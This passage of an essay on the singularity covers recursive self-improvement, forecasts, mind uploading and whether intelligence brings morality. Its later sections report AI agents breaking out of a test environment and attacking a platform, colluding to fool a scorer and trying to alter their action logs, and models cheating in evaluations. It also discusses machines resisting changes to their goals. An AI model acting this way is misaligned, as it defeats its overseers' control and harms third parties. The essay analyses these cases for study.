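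Burtsev's scenarios illustrate how much the loop could matter. In his model, AI without feedback takes 24 years to reach human level and 96 to reach superintelligence. Feedback that never crosses the threshold cuts these times to 21 and 74 years, and the strongest feedback he considers cuts them to 4.5 and just under 5 years. He based the 24 years on expert surveys but chose the feedback strengths for illustration, so the results aren't forecasts.

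### Evidence from the laboratories

The most detailed public evidence that the loop exists comes from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic's own institute published in 2026. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

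Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Even an eightfold gain over 16 index points would be about 14% per point, slightly below the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

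Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The task compares models and people fairly, but the starting program left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns that real training would speed up far less.

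In another test, agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week closing about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 combined hours, with about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested had no such score, and reviewers rejected both of their papers.

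Choosing what to work on is harder to measure. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked various models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

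Anthropic argues that this weakness may not matter much, since brilliant new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It has also found that people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic sells the AI it is assessing, but it has good evidence that AI speeds up parts of AI research. Its evidence on whether each improvement makes the next one easier is much weaker.

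METR, an independent evaluator, measures AI progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic reports that on software tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a time horizon of about an hour and a half in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours a year later. Time horizons had been doubling every seven months, but now double roughly every four.

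The shorter doubling time means progress accelerated on this measure. It does not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because companies were also buying more chips and hiring more people. The choice of scale also matters, as in Hutter's chess example, since a system that could finish tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely intelligent.

Researchers are also unsure how much of the progress comes from better algorithms and how much from more chips. They normally attribute to algorithms whatever growth in capability the extra computing doesn't explain, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that estimates of the computing used for models since 2024 are uncertain. If those estimates are too high, researchers may have underestimated algorithmic progress, and the threshold could be lower than 15%.

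That would favour Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, but only up to a point. Cunningham and colleagues add that many algorithmic improvements help mainly large models. One study found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that pattern is inherent to algorithms, progress from better software alone will eventually stall. But the pattern may exist only because researchers had ever larger computers and looked for ideas that suited them.

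### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over the research.

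The researchers interviewed disagreed about what would happen after that, with those at universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more because they see unreleased systems, but they also work where people expect AI to succeed. The university researchers may be more aware of how often promises about AI have not been met. The interviews can't show which group is right.

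They also do not show what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part. They found some invitees by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through recommendations and professional contacts, so people who consider the idea silly were probably less likely to be included. The definition they gave participants required only exponential growth, a much weaker claim than a mathematical singularity.

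Forecasts collected at about the same time were more cautious. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, made a bolder forecast in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Such a system could exist while r was still below 1, because AI could do all the research without making it go ever faster.

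### What would settle it

The clearest test would be to give similar research teams the same number of people and chips but successive generations of AI, then measure how much each team improves the next system. If every generation added more than the last by a large enough margin, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's strong hypothesis would be much better supported. If staff became several times as productive but algorithms improved no faster than before, that would show the bottleneck Thorstad describes.

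No company has published such a test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes, such as asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. They also want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments, and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

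Jafari and colleagues propose using records that companies already keep to check whether improvement rises more than proportionally with capability. Burtsev warns that a benchmark curve alone can mislead, because a company that keeps spending more can progress quickly while its reproduction number is below 1. The records would therefore help only if they also included the money, people and chips that went into each improvement.

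Most of these figures are available only inside the companies. Seventeen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the AI systems best at coding and research for their own use. If they do, outsiders may be unable to measure the loop when it matters most.

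## Whether there is a threshold and whether anyone could see past it

If companies keep their best systems to themselves, outsiders may not know how fast AI is improving. Vinge thought the problem was more fundamental, because people couldn't foresee what a superhuman mind would do even if they could observe it directly. On his view, the singularity is a threshold beyond which forecasting fails. Other writers expect a long period of change with no such threshold, and some think the threshold depends on the observer.

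### Vinge's wall

Vinge encountered the problem as a novelist. In a 1983 magazine piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he complained that the coming of greater minds made it impossible to write realistically about an interstellar future. A writer who set a story more than a century ahead, he said, needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

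The reasoning is roughly that people forecast history by imagining what other people will do, which works because their minds are alike. Once greater minds do the inventing, the creative impetus no longer comes from us, as Vinge put it in 2001. To work out what such a mind would invent, a forecaster would have to do its thinking, and anyone who could do that would already be its equal.

In 1993, Vinge added an analogy with animals, which often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans run "what ifs" and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from animals, so "our models must be discarded". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he called things beyond that point "completely unknowable". In *What If the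 Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he compared them to opera as a flatworm would imagine it.

He was much more definite about the date: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. His main evidence was the steady improvement in computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times too weak.

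The forecast will have failed if no superhuman mind exists by the end of 2030. The claim that people can't see past the threshold is harder to test, since nobody can check it until the event has happened.

### Forecasting the unforeseeable

Mantatov and Tutubalin notice a paradox in arguments for a coming singularity. Supporters point to precursors, such as the self-driving economy that Marx described, but they must also predict a state of society that is unpredictable by definition. The precursors are good evidence only if they are a guide to what follows, and in that case the singularity isn't much of a break. Mantatov and Tutubalin add that Korotayev's milder "singularity zone" is hard to tell apart from the ordinary development of science, art and morality.

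This isn't a strict contradiction, because Vinge could predict a date and a cause without predicting the result, just as anyone can predict that a referee will toss a coin at three o'clock without predicting how it will land. It becomes a problem when the same writer also describes the result, as nearly all of them do. Mantatov and Tutubalin expect an ally, and Kurzweil expects a merger. In *Vinge responds* (1998), Vinge said that he liked to speculate about the posthuman world too, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so".

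That message came out of a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organized. His *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and thirteen did. Bostrom, one of the thirteen, made the practical objection in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) that if people can know nothing about the world after the singularity, they have no reason to bring it about in one way rather than another.

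The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed starting with what no machine can do. Physics almost certainly rules out signals faster than light, for example. In 1982 researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s, so present knowledge may well imply further limits that nobody has worked out. Nielsen hoped that computer science would supply more. The proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson reported in November 2026, imply that for large tables of numbers, even a superintelligence can't compute the permanent with nearly as few additions and multiplications as the determinant needs. Such limits hold for any mind, but they leave open almost everything people want to know. Nielsen wasn't sure people could learn much from them about politics or the economy.

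We may be able to predict more from a superintelligence's goals. A weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's moves but can predict that it will win, because he knows what it is trying to do. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when it is built, and get a fairly short list of possible futures. It might still be hard to work out what some of those futures would look like, such as a universe with as much pleasure as possible.

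Hutter predicts, without knowing anyone's values, that in a society of many competing minds, those that want computing resources will acquire more of them and spread until they are the majority. This prediction holds only if many minds compete, and Bostrom suspected they would not. Bostrom's own method has a worse weakness. If the makers made a serious mistake about the machine's goals, people would correctly predict that it would achieve its goals but be wrong about what those goals were.

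Hanson rejected the idea of a wall and said the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He thought goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans can think abstractly about minds quite unlike their own, and groups of people understand things that no member understands alone. Nielsen argued that a forecast is useful if it treats some outcomes as more likely than others. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but an informed observer could give it a very high probability.

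Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he retreated to a weaker one, that progress after the singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The weaker claim avoids the paradox, because people can say something about a future they understand poorly. But it also removes most of the reason for believing in a threshold, since understanding can decline gradually.

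The limit on prediction could be like a fog, which moves with the observer, or like a wall, which stays at a fixed date. If it is a fog and people in 2026 can say something useful about 2046, people in 2030 should be able to do the same for 2050. If it is a wall at 2035, the useful range shrinks from nine years to five over the same period. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had already noticed the range shrinking, because the unknowable part of the future had once seemed millions of years away and now seemed close. Anyone with a large collection of dated forecasts could measure how far ahead they still beat chance. The evidence for a wall would be a range that kept shrinking towards the same date, since a faster pace of ordinary change could also shrink the range.

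### Insiders and outsiders

Hutter's simulated world raises a different difficulty because its inhabitants never cross a threshold. They speed up along with their surroundings, so they don't notice the acceleration. If their computer speeds up hyperbolically, their endless future fits into a finite stretch of our time, and the outside world eventually appears to them to stop.

People watching from outside can at first record events and replay them in slow motion. But if the simulated world runs a thousand times faster than they can follow, one day of it takes nearly three years to watch, so they fall further behind. Later their equipment can't keep up either, and they can measure only coarse physical properties. Hutter adds that the inhabitants would have good reasons to compress their information. Perfectly compressed data look like random noise, because any remaining pattern could be used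 to shorten them further. The outsiders might therefore see only noise and no longer connect it with intelligence.

Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one. But outsiders would remember who built the computers, so they could know that intelligence was at work even if they saw only noise, just as an eavesdropper on an encrypted line can know that two people are talking. And insiders would fail to notice the explosion only if everything around them sped up too. An AI in our world would notice, because laboratories, courts and people would not speed up to match, and it would spend most of its time waiting for them.

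The outsiders' loss of understanding matters less in another of Hutter's cases, where the machines keep turning more matter into computers instead of improving a fixed amount of it. Outsiders would then compete for resources with something that outclassed them and would probably have to flee, so they would notice the expansion even without understanding it.

The answer depends on the kind of threshold. Whether events have become incomprehensible depends on the observer, but whether a machine can outperform 20,000 experts, or whether anyone can still switch it off, is the same for everyone. Vinge (1998), in *Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, accepted that people who became more than human would see only a horizon, which recedes as they approach it. He still preferred "singularity" because the change might be as great as that from an embryo to a child, and it would be odd to say that the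 embryo had simply been enhanced.

The futurist Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer. He thought most people had already passed theirs, since they have no working model of their civilization. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who thought a gentle version of the singularity had happened centuries ago. If losing track of events is enough to count as a singularity, that person may have been right, but then the singularity isn't a stage of technical progress.

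### Claims that it has already begun

Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The event horizon is only the edge of a black hole, and the Long Now Foundation explains that the singularity lies at the centre. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon, which fits Altman's remark that the takeoff is "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

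If Altman meant a point of no return, only a permanent halt to the research, such as one imposed by governments, could prove him wrong. Hutter had already suggested in 2012 that we might be past that point, and compared society to a spaceship that could in principle escape a black hole but whose engines are too weak. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. That version is easier to check, but Altman claimed only a "larval version" of self-improvement, in which people use AI to build better AI.

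Altman's main point is that the transition is "one smooth curve", an exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true of exponentials, and it undermines his announcement. Something that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger in ten years, and was about a thousandth of its size ten years ago. That holds in every year on the curve, so the curve can't show that the takeoff started in 2025 and not in 1925. A sudden jump in ability, equal to several years of the usual progress, would show that the curve isn't smooth. (Smooth doesn't mean safe, either. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that the essay tries to reassure people when the default outcome is "not fine".)

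In the essay, Altman also expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and the year's mathematical proofs have borne this out. He thought robots that do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. These forecasts are a good test of his judgement about AI but not of the singularity, because all of them could come true without one. He also predicted that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Under Vinge's strong definition, nobody past the threshold could say that with any confidence.

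In another passage, Altman wrote, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine." This makes the claim nearly impossible to refute, because both people's amazement and their lack of it count as evidence for it.

In July 2026 Altman went further and said that we are now in the singularity. Elon Musk wrote much the same on X, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. Neither man named an observation that would prove him wrong. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports both remarks, which came shortly after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

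Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that to count as the singularity, the AI would have to escape human control, set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. By this test the singularity had not arrived, because the models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

Jackson's condition about goals should be more precise. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had given them that aim, though they probably adopted it to help with the assigned task. A clearer sign of meeting the condition would be agents that kept pursuing an aim after the task had ended, when it no longer served anything people had asked for. The self-support condition is already clearer, since an AI would meet it if it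 could pay for and maintain its own computers without its owners' help.

Disagreement about whether the singularity has begun is little evidence either way. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* describes a "soft takeoff" that lasts years, and people may debate when it begins and ends. But people would also argue about whether a singularity had begun if none were happening. Vinge's list of scenarios even puts a singularity that doesn't happen in the same category as one that nobody can recognize.

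### Vinge's symptoms

In 1993 Vinge wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the growing complexity of chip design. Thorstad's figures for chips show that this leveling off did not happen.

By 1998 he was more worried about software. He proposed, half in jest, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of the hardware adds the same amount. He then ranked failure to manage complex software as the second most likely scenario, and thought it would prevent a singularity. But machines could still reach the human level under a logarithmic law. Genewein and colleagues' example, in which ability rises steadily while computing grows exponentially, has the same form.

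Vinge thought a singularity was likely if engineers of very powerful systems stopped specifying every step and turned to unpredictable methods like those of biology. He expected that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. This shift has largely happened, since developers now train neural networks instead of writing out their rules, and the networks can give different answers to the same question. But it is only a weak sign of a singularity, because training would have been useful even if AI had stopped well short of human ability.

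Vinge's economic signs are more demanding. One is persistent technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving between industries. Distinguishing this from a long recession would take years of data. The other is that the most effective research organizations are no longer short of scientists and engineers. In 2026 AI does much of the engineering in AI research, but people still choose most of the problems and check the results, so the shortage now seems to be of people with good judgement. If AI took over that work too, companies would have little reason to compete for researchers, and outsiders could see the change in job advertisements and salaries even if the companies published nothing about their models.

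## Whether humans would take part and whether the result would be good

If AI took over both the engineering and the judgement in research, progress could continue without people. Chalmers sees four possible places for humans in a world of superintelligent machines, which are extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans would live apart from the machines, perhaps in a virtual world of their own. Under inferiority, they would share a world with minds that thought enormously faster. Hanson argues that people should care more about whether such machines obey the law than whether they share human values. Chalmers answers that much more powerful machines would have little reason to obey our laws, and that their own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

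Integration means people become superintelligent themselves, and it fits the word "transhuman" best. Chalmers thinks people who wanted to keep up with the machines would eventually have to leave their biological brains behind and run on computers. Depending on what a person is, they might then be taking part in the new stage, or they might have died and been replaced by something that resembled them.

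### The person as a pattern

Kurzweil, like Moravec, answers that a person is a pattern that lasts while its matter changes. The body constantly replaces the molecules in its cells, and nobody thinks of this as dying. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The shape can last for years, though the water is different at every moment. If he is the pattern, he would survive in a computer that continued it.

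But there are two kinds of pattern. A novel exists wherever there is a copy of it, so burning the manuscript doesn't destroy the novel if another copy survives. A wave also moves through different water, but an exactly similar wave on another beach is a different wave. Kurzweil's stream is like the wave, whereas uploading by copying would preserve a person only if people are like novels.

The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that if a person is simply a pattern, as patternism holds, then two computers running that pattern would both be that person. Yet they would soon have different thoughts, and one person can't be two people. A patternist can add that the pattern must follow a continuous path through space and time. That excludes the duplicates, but it also excludes anyone whose scan goes to a computer across the room. Kurzweil saw the difficulty and, in a passage that Martin quotes,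 asks whether he would be the original or the copy if someone copied his pattern.

Schneider and Joseph Corabi used the same requirement against destructive uploading, since a person might vanish in Australia and reappear in the United States without crossing the places between. Chalmers replies that a university can move this way when a decree relocates it to another town. This shows that some objects can do so, but a university's governors can decide where it is, and nobody has that power over a person's location.

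### Three ways to upload Dave

Chalmers imagines uploading a man called Dave, and asks whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be Dave. These are separate questions, because an identical twin of Dave would be conscious without being Dave.

On consciousness, Chalmers imagines tiny devices that replace Dave's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what the neuron did. Dave's behaviour never changes, but his consciousness must stop suddenly, fade or stay. A sudden stop would mean that replacing a single neuron ended his consciousness, which is hard to believe. If it faded, Dave might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that a clear-headed person could be so wrong about his own experience, and concludes that consciousness stays.

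Chalmers grants that it is logically possible for consciousness to fade. Someone who thinks consciousness is biological can compare it to wetness, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anything wet. Chalmers thinks it is more like computing, which a simulated computer really does.

Whether the upload would be Dave may depend on the method. In destructive uploading, technicians destroy Dave's brain as they scan it, then run a model of it on a computer. The model has Dave's memories, character and plans because Dave had them. People who think psychological continuity makes someone the same person will say he has survived, while those who think a person is a living organism, or needs the same living brain, will say he has died.

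Non-destructive uploading, in which the scanner leaves the brain unharmed, supplies the main argument that he has died. Afterwards there are two candidates, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave goes home to Dave's family, and most people would regard DigiDave as a copy. The argument then runs:

1. If the brain survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. Destroying the brain doesn't change who DigiDave is.
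3. So if the technicians destroy the brain, DigiDave is still not Dave, and Dave is dead.

One answer is that Dave is whoever continues him most closely, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave if he doesn't. Oddly, this means that if a technician forgot to destroy the original, Dave would not wake up in the computer, even though nothing in the computer was different.

Gradual uploading points the other way. Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with an equivalent circuit every month for 100 months.

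1. After the first month, the man with 1% of his brain in silicon is Dave.
2. Each later replacement is just as small, so the person after it is the person before it.
3. If A is B, and B is C, then A is C.
4. So the person with a silicon brain after 100 months is Dave.

Anyone who rejects the second step has to identify the month in which Dave dies. This is harder if the replacements are smaller. The surgeons could finish in the same time by replacing neurons one at a time, at about 330 a second, and one of those single-neuron replacements would have to kill him.

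Dave might instead die gradually, as a heap of sand stops being a heap although the removal of no single grain makes the difference. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains would then be killing us too. That reply is not decisive, because ordinary replacement leaves a living brain that maintains itself, and the surgeons' circuits do not. Someone who thinks people are organisms can therefore believe that the circuits would kill Dave without believing that ordinary replacement kills us.

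Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives it over 100 months, he should survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to see why instant replacement would differ in principle. But instant replacement is destructive uploading, which is death according to the previous argument. A critic can reject the step from fast to instant replacement by saying that Dave survives through the intermediate brains. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one by one, it remains the same ship, but a ship that they build from scratch to the same plan is a new one.

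All of this assumes that a device can do exactly what a neuron does. Greenfield objected that neurons keep changing with experience. Chalmers answered that the devices would have to copy these changes too, which makes them harder to build but not impossible in principle.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading. He cites a 2009 survey in which 931 philosophers were asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. When the organizers repeated the survey in 2020, they asked directly about uploading, and 27% chose survival and 54% death.

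### Whether identity is what matters

Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about whether a future person will be them. Suppose surgeons put each half of Dave's brain into a new body, and either half can sustain his memories and character. If only one half survived the operation, Dave would survive, whichever half it was. If both survive, Dave can't be both of the resulting people, and there is no reason to pick one. So, strictly speaking, Dave no longer exists. But it seems absurd that this should be as bad as death, when either half alone would have been enough for him to survive.

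Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is whether someone in the future has the right psychological links to the original person, not whether they are the same person. After the operation, both BioDave and DigiDave have those links to Dave. Chalmers considers this the best reply to the argument about them, because Dave can have what matters in both, though it doesn't settle which of them would own his house.

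Chalmers also takes seriously a still more deflationary view, that the deep kind of survival people want doesn't exist. Buddhists who deny a permanent self would agree. If this view is right, uploading wouldn't be much worse than waking up in the morning, because waking up doesn't provide that kind of survival either.

A person's psychological links to their later self come in degrees, which matters to anyone who hopes to become superintelligent. Suppose an enhanced person kept a random 95% of their memories and traits each year and replaced the rest. About 8% of the originals would remain after 50 years, and 0.6% after 100. Chalmers thinks the original person survives gradual enhancement if each stage is reasonably continuous with the last. Parfit would agree that the chain is unbroken, but could add that the original person has less and less reason to care about the later stages. A person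 could become posthuman this way without dying on any particular day, but keep almost nothing they had wanted to preserve.

Martin rejects the whole approach. She is responding to Bostrom, who wrote in an introduction to transhumanism that it makes little difference to survival whether someone runs on a silicon chip or on the grey lump in their skull. Martin answers that a person has a body and is more than an intellect, with an inner life of memories, illusions and daydreams. However, Bostrom's uploads could have simulated bodies or use robots, so needing some kind of body doesn't rule them out. Martin also holds that a person's essence is mental and spiritual, not biological. Her case against uploading therefore depends less on the body than on her belief that no machine can be conscious.

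The framings of the singularity differ in how much of this they need.

| Framing | Must machines be conscious? | Must people survive uploading? |
|---|---|---|
| Good's and Chalmers's intelligence explosion | No | No |
| Moravec's machine descendants | Only if their lives are to matter in themselves | No |
| Kurzweil's merger | Yes | Yes, at least when it is gradual |
| Tipler's resurrection | Yes | Yes, even with no physical link to the dead |
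| Mantatov and Tutubalin's alliance | No | No, if people keep their bodies |

### Whether intelligence brings morality

People who keep their bodies will depend on what the machines want. Mantatov and Tutubalin rely here on Nazaretyan's appeal to Socrates and Confucius. They don't turn it into an argument, but their conclusion needs something like the following:

1. What is good is something that a mind can discover by reasoning.
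2. A mind that fully understands what is good will want to do it.
3. A superintelligence would understand what is good better than people do.
4. So a superintelligence would want to do good, at least more reliably than people.

The second premise comes from Socrates, who held that people do wrong only out of ignorance. Confucius gives the argument less support. He thought people become good through long practice with their families, teachers and the rites, so wisdom in his sense requires much more than cleverness.

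The opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.
2. This skill can serve any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.
3. A mind can have the skill to any degree and still lack whatever would make moral truths move it to act.
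4. So almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The third premise is easiest to accept for followers of David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without a desire. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view, because even if some moral beliefs do motivate, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might never acquire those beliefs. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this indifference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning his life around it.

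Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out moral insight, which is useful because a machine's power over the world depends on its skill at planning, whether or not a philosopher would call it fully rational. One can still object that he wins the argument by definition, but the real disagreement is whether a mind could understand everything else superbly and still fail to understand morality or not care about it.

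People also cannot count on a badly designed machine to reform itself. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone, including itself, from changing them. One exception is a machine whose makers gave it the goal of becoming compassionate.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It means we can't infer that a machine will be good from the fact that it will be very intelligent, and Mantatov and Tutubalin's argument depends on that inference. The thesis doesn't imply that a superintelligence would probably be hostile, or that its makers could easily give it whatever goal they chose.

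Chalmers describes the dispute as one between Hume and Immanuel Kant, who thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and rationality grows with intelligence, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers notes several gaps in this reasoning. Intelligence might grow without rationality, and Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality. Intelligence might also shape a mind's values without making them moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He adds that a Kantian world would have a drawback for the machines' makers, because later machines might find the values people had given them irrational and reject them.

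### What the behaviour of AI systems can show

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI meant about 1,200 agents to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they worked together to find a way to fool the scoring program. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check them. Some joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their task. At least one refused, reasoning that the activity was malicious.

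People usually admire cooperation and self-sacrifice, but here the agents used both in a plan to cheat. Bostrom would expect this, since skill at working together can serve any goal. A follower of Socrates could reply that the agents could state the rule but didn't understand why breaking it was wrong. That may be true, but the reply is empty unless someone can test for understanding without relying on good behaviour.

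The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap between recognizing a rule and obeying it. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in tests of hacking skill. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others, and AISI infers that training methods strongly influence cheating.

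Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also shows how widely models differ. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. In one case, an agent meant to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

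These rates measure behavior, which is only indirect evidence of a model's final goals. A model that deletes the wrong file may be careless rather than malicious. A low rate is good for users, but a machine that aimed to gain people's trust would also behave well whenever it detected signs of a test.

The orthogonality thesis is only that other kinds of mind are possible, so no record of well-behaved models could refute it. Evidence from today's systems cannot refute the strong form of ethical rationalism either, because its defenders can say that no present model fully understands what is good. A weaker form, in which every gain in intelligence brings some gain in morality, is testable, and AISI's results count against it. They count equally against the fear that models inevitably behave worse as they become more capable. A better test would be to train equally capable models towards different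 goals, make all of them more capable, and see whether their values converge.

### A good successor without humans

A superintelligence could be good even if no humans were left. Chalmers says that if people had to choose between enhancing humanity and creating "an objectively better species", the moral argument could go either way, but self-interest favours enhancement.

Someone who would call this a success can argue that knowledge, love and happiness make a future good, whichever species has them. Insisting that the species be human looks like favouring one's own race. A machine civilization might also last far longer than ours and contain many more lives. Moravec thinks of the machines as our children, and parents don't regard their lives as failures when their children surpass and outlive them.

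But parents would have died anyway, and their children don't usually cause their deaths. The more than eight billion people alive now have plans of their own and haven't agreed to be replaced. This objection is somewhat weaker if nobody dies early, for example if people have fewer and fewer children over several centuries.

Other objections would remain. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that people who sided with humanity against them would not be making a mistake, because nobody has to judge from a viewpoint outside human life. G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if they could replace it with something more valuable.

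Another risk is that the successors would not be conscious. Bostrom has described a world of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them as a Disneyland without children. No agreed test for machine consciousness exists, so people who let machines replace them would be relying on an unproven theory of consciousness to make a decision that nobody could reverse.

Mantatov and Tutubalin judge the future by whether humanity continues to exist indefinitely, so they would consider a future without humans a failure however wise the machines were. They ask whether non-human subjects could "irreversibly eliminate the human mode of being" and lead the singularity into an evolutionary dead end.

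The two sides might not agree on whether humans had disappeared. Suppose that over a century everyone chose to upload gradually, until no biological brains were left. Kurzweil would say humanity had survived, while someone who thinks people are organisms would say it had slowly killed itself. The uploads would remember being human and would probably side with Kurzweil. Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading becomes common, the belief that it kills people will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". But the uploads' confidence would not settle the question, because they would say the same thing even if the people they remembered being had died.
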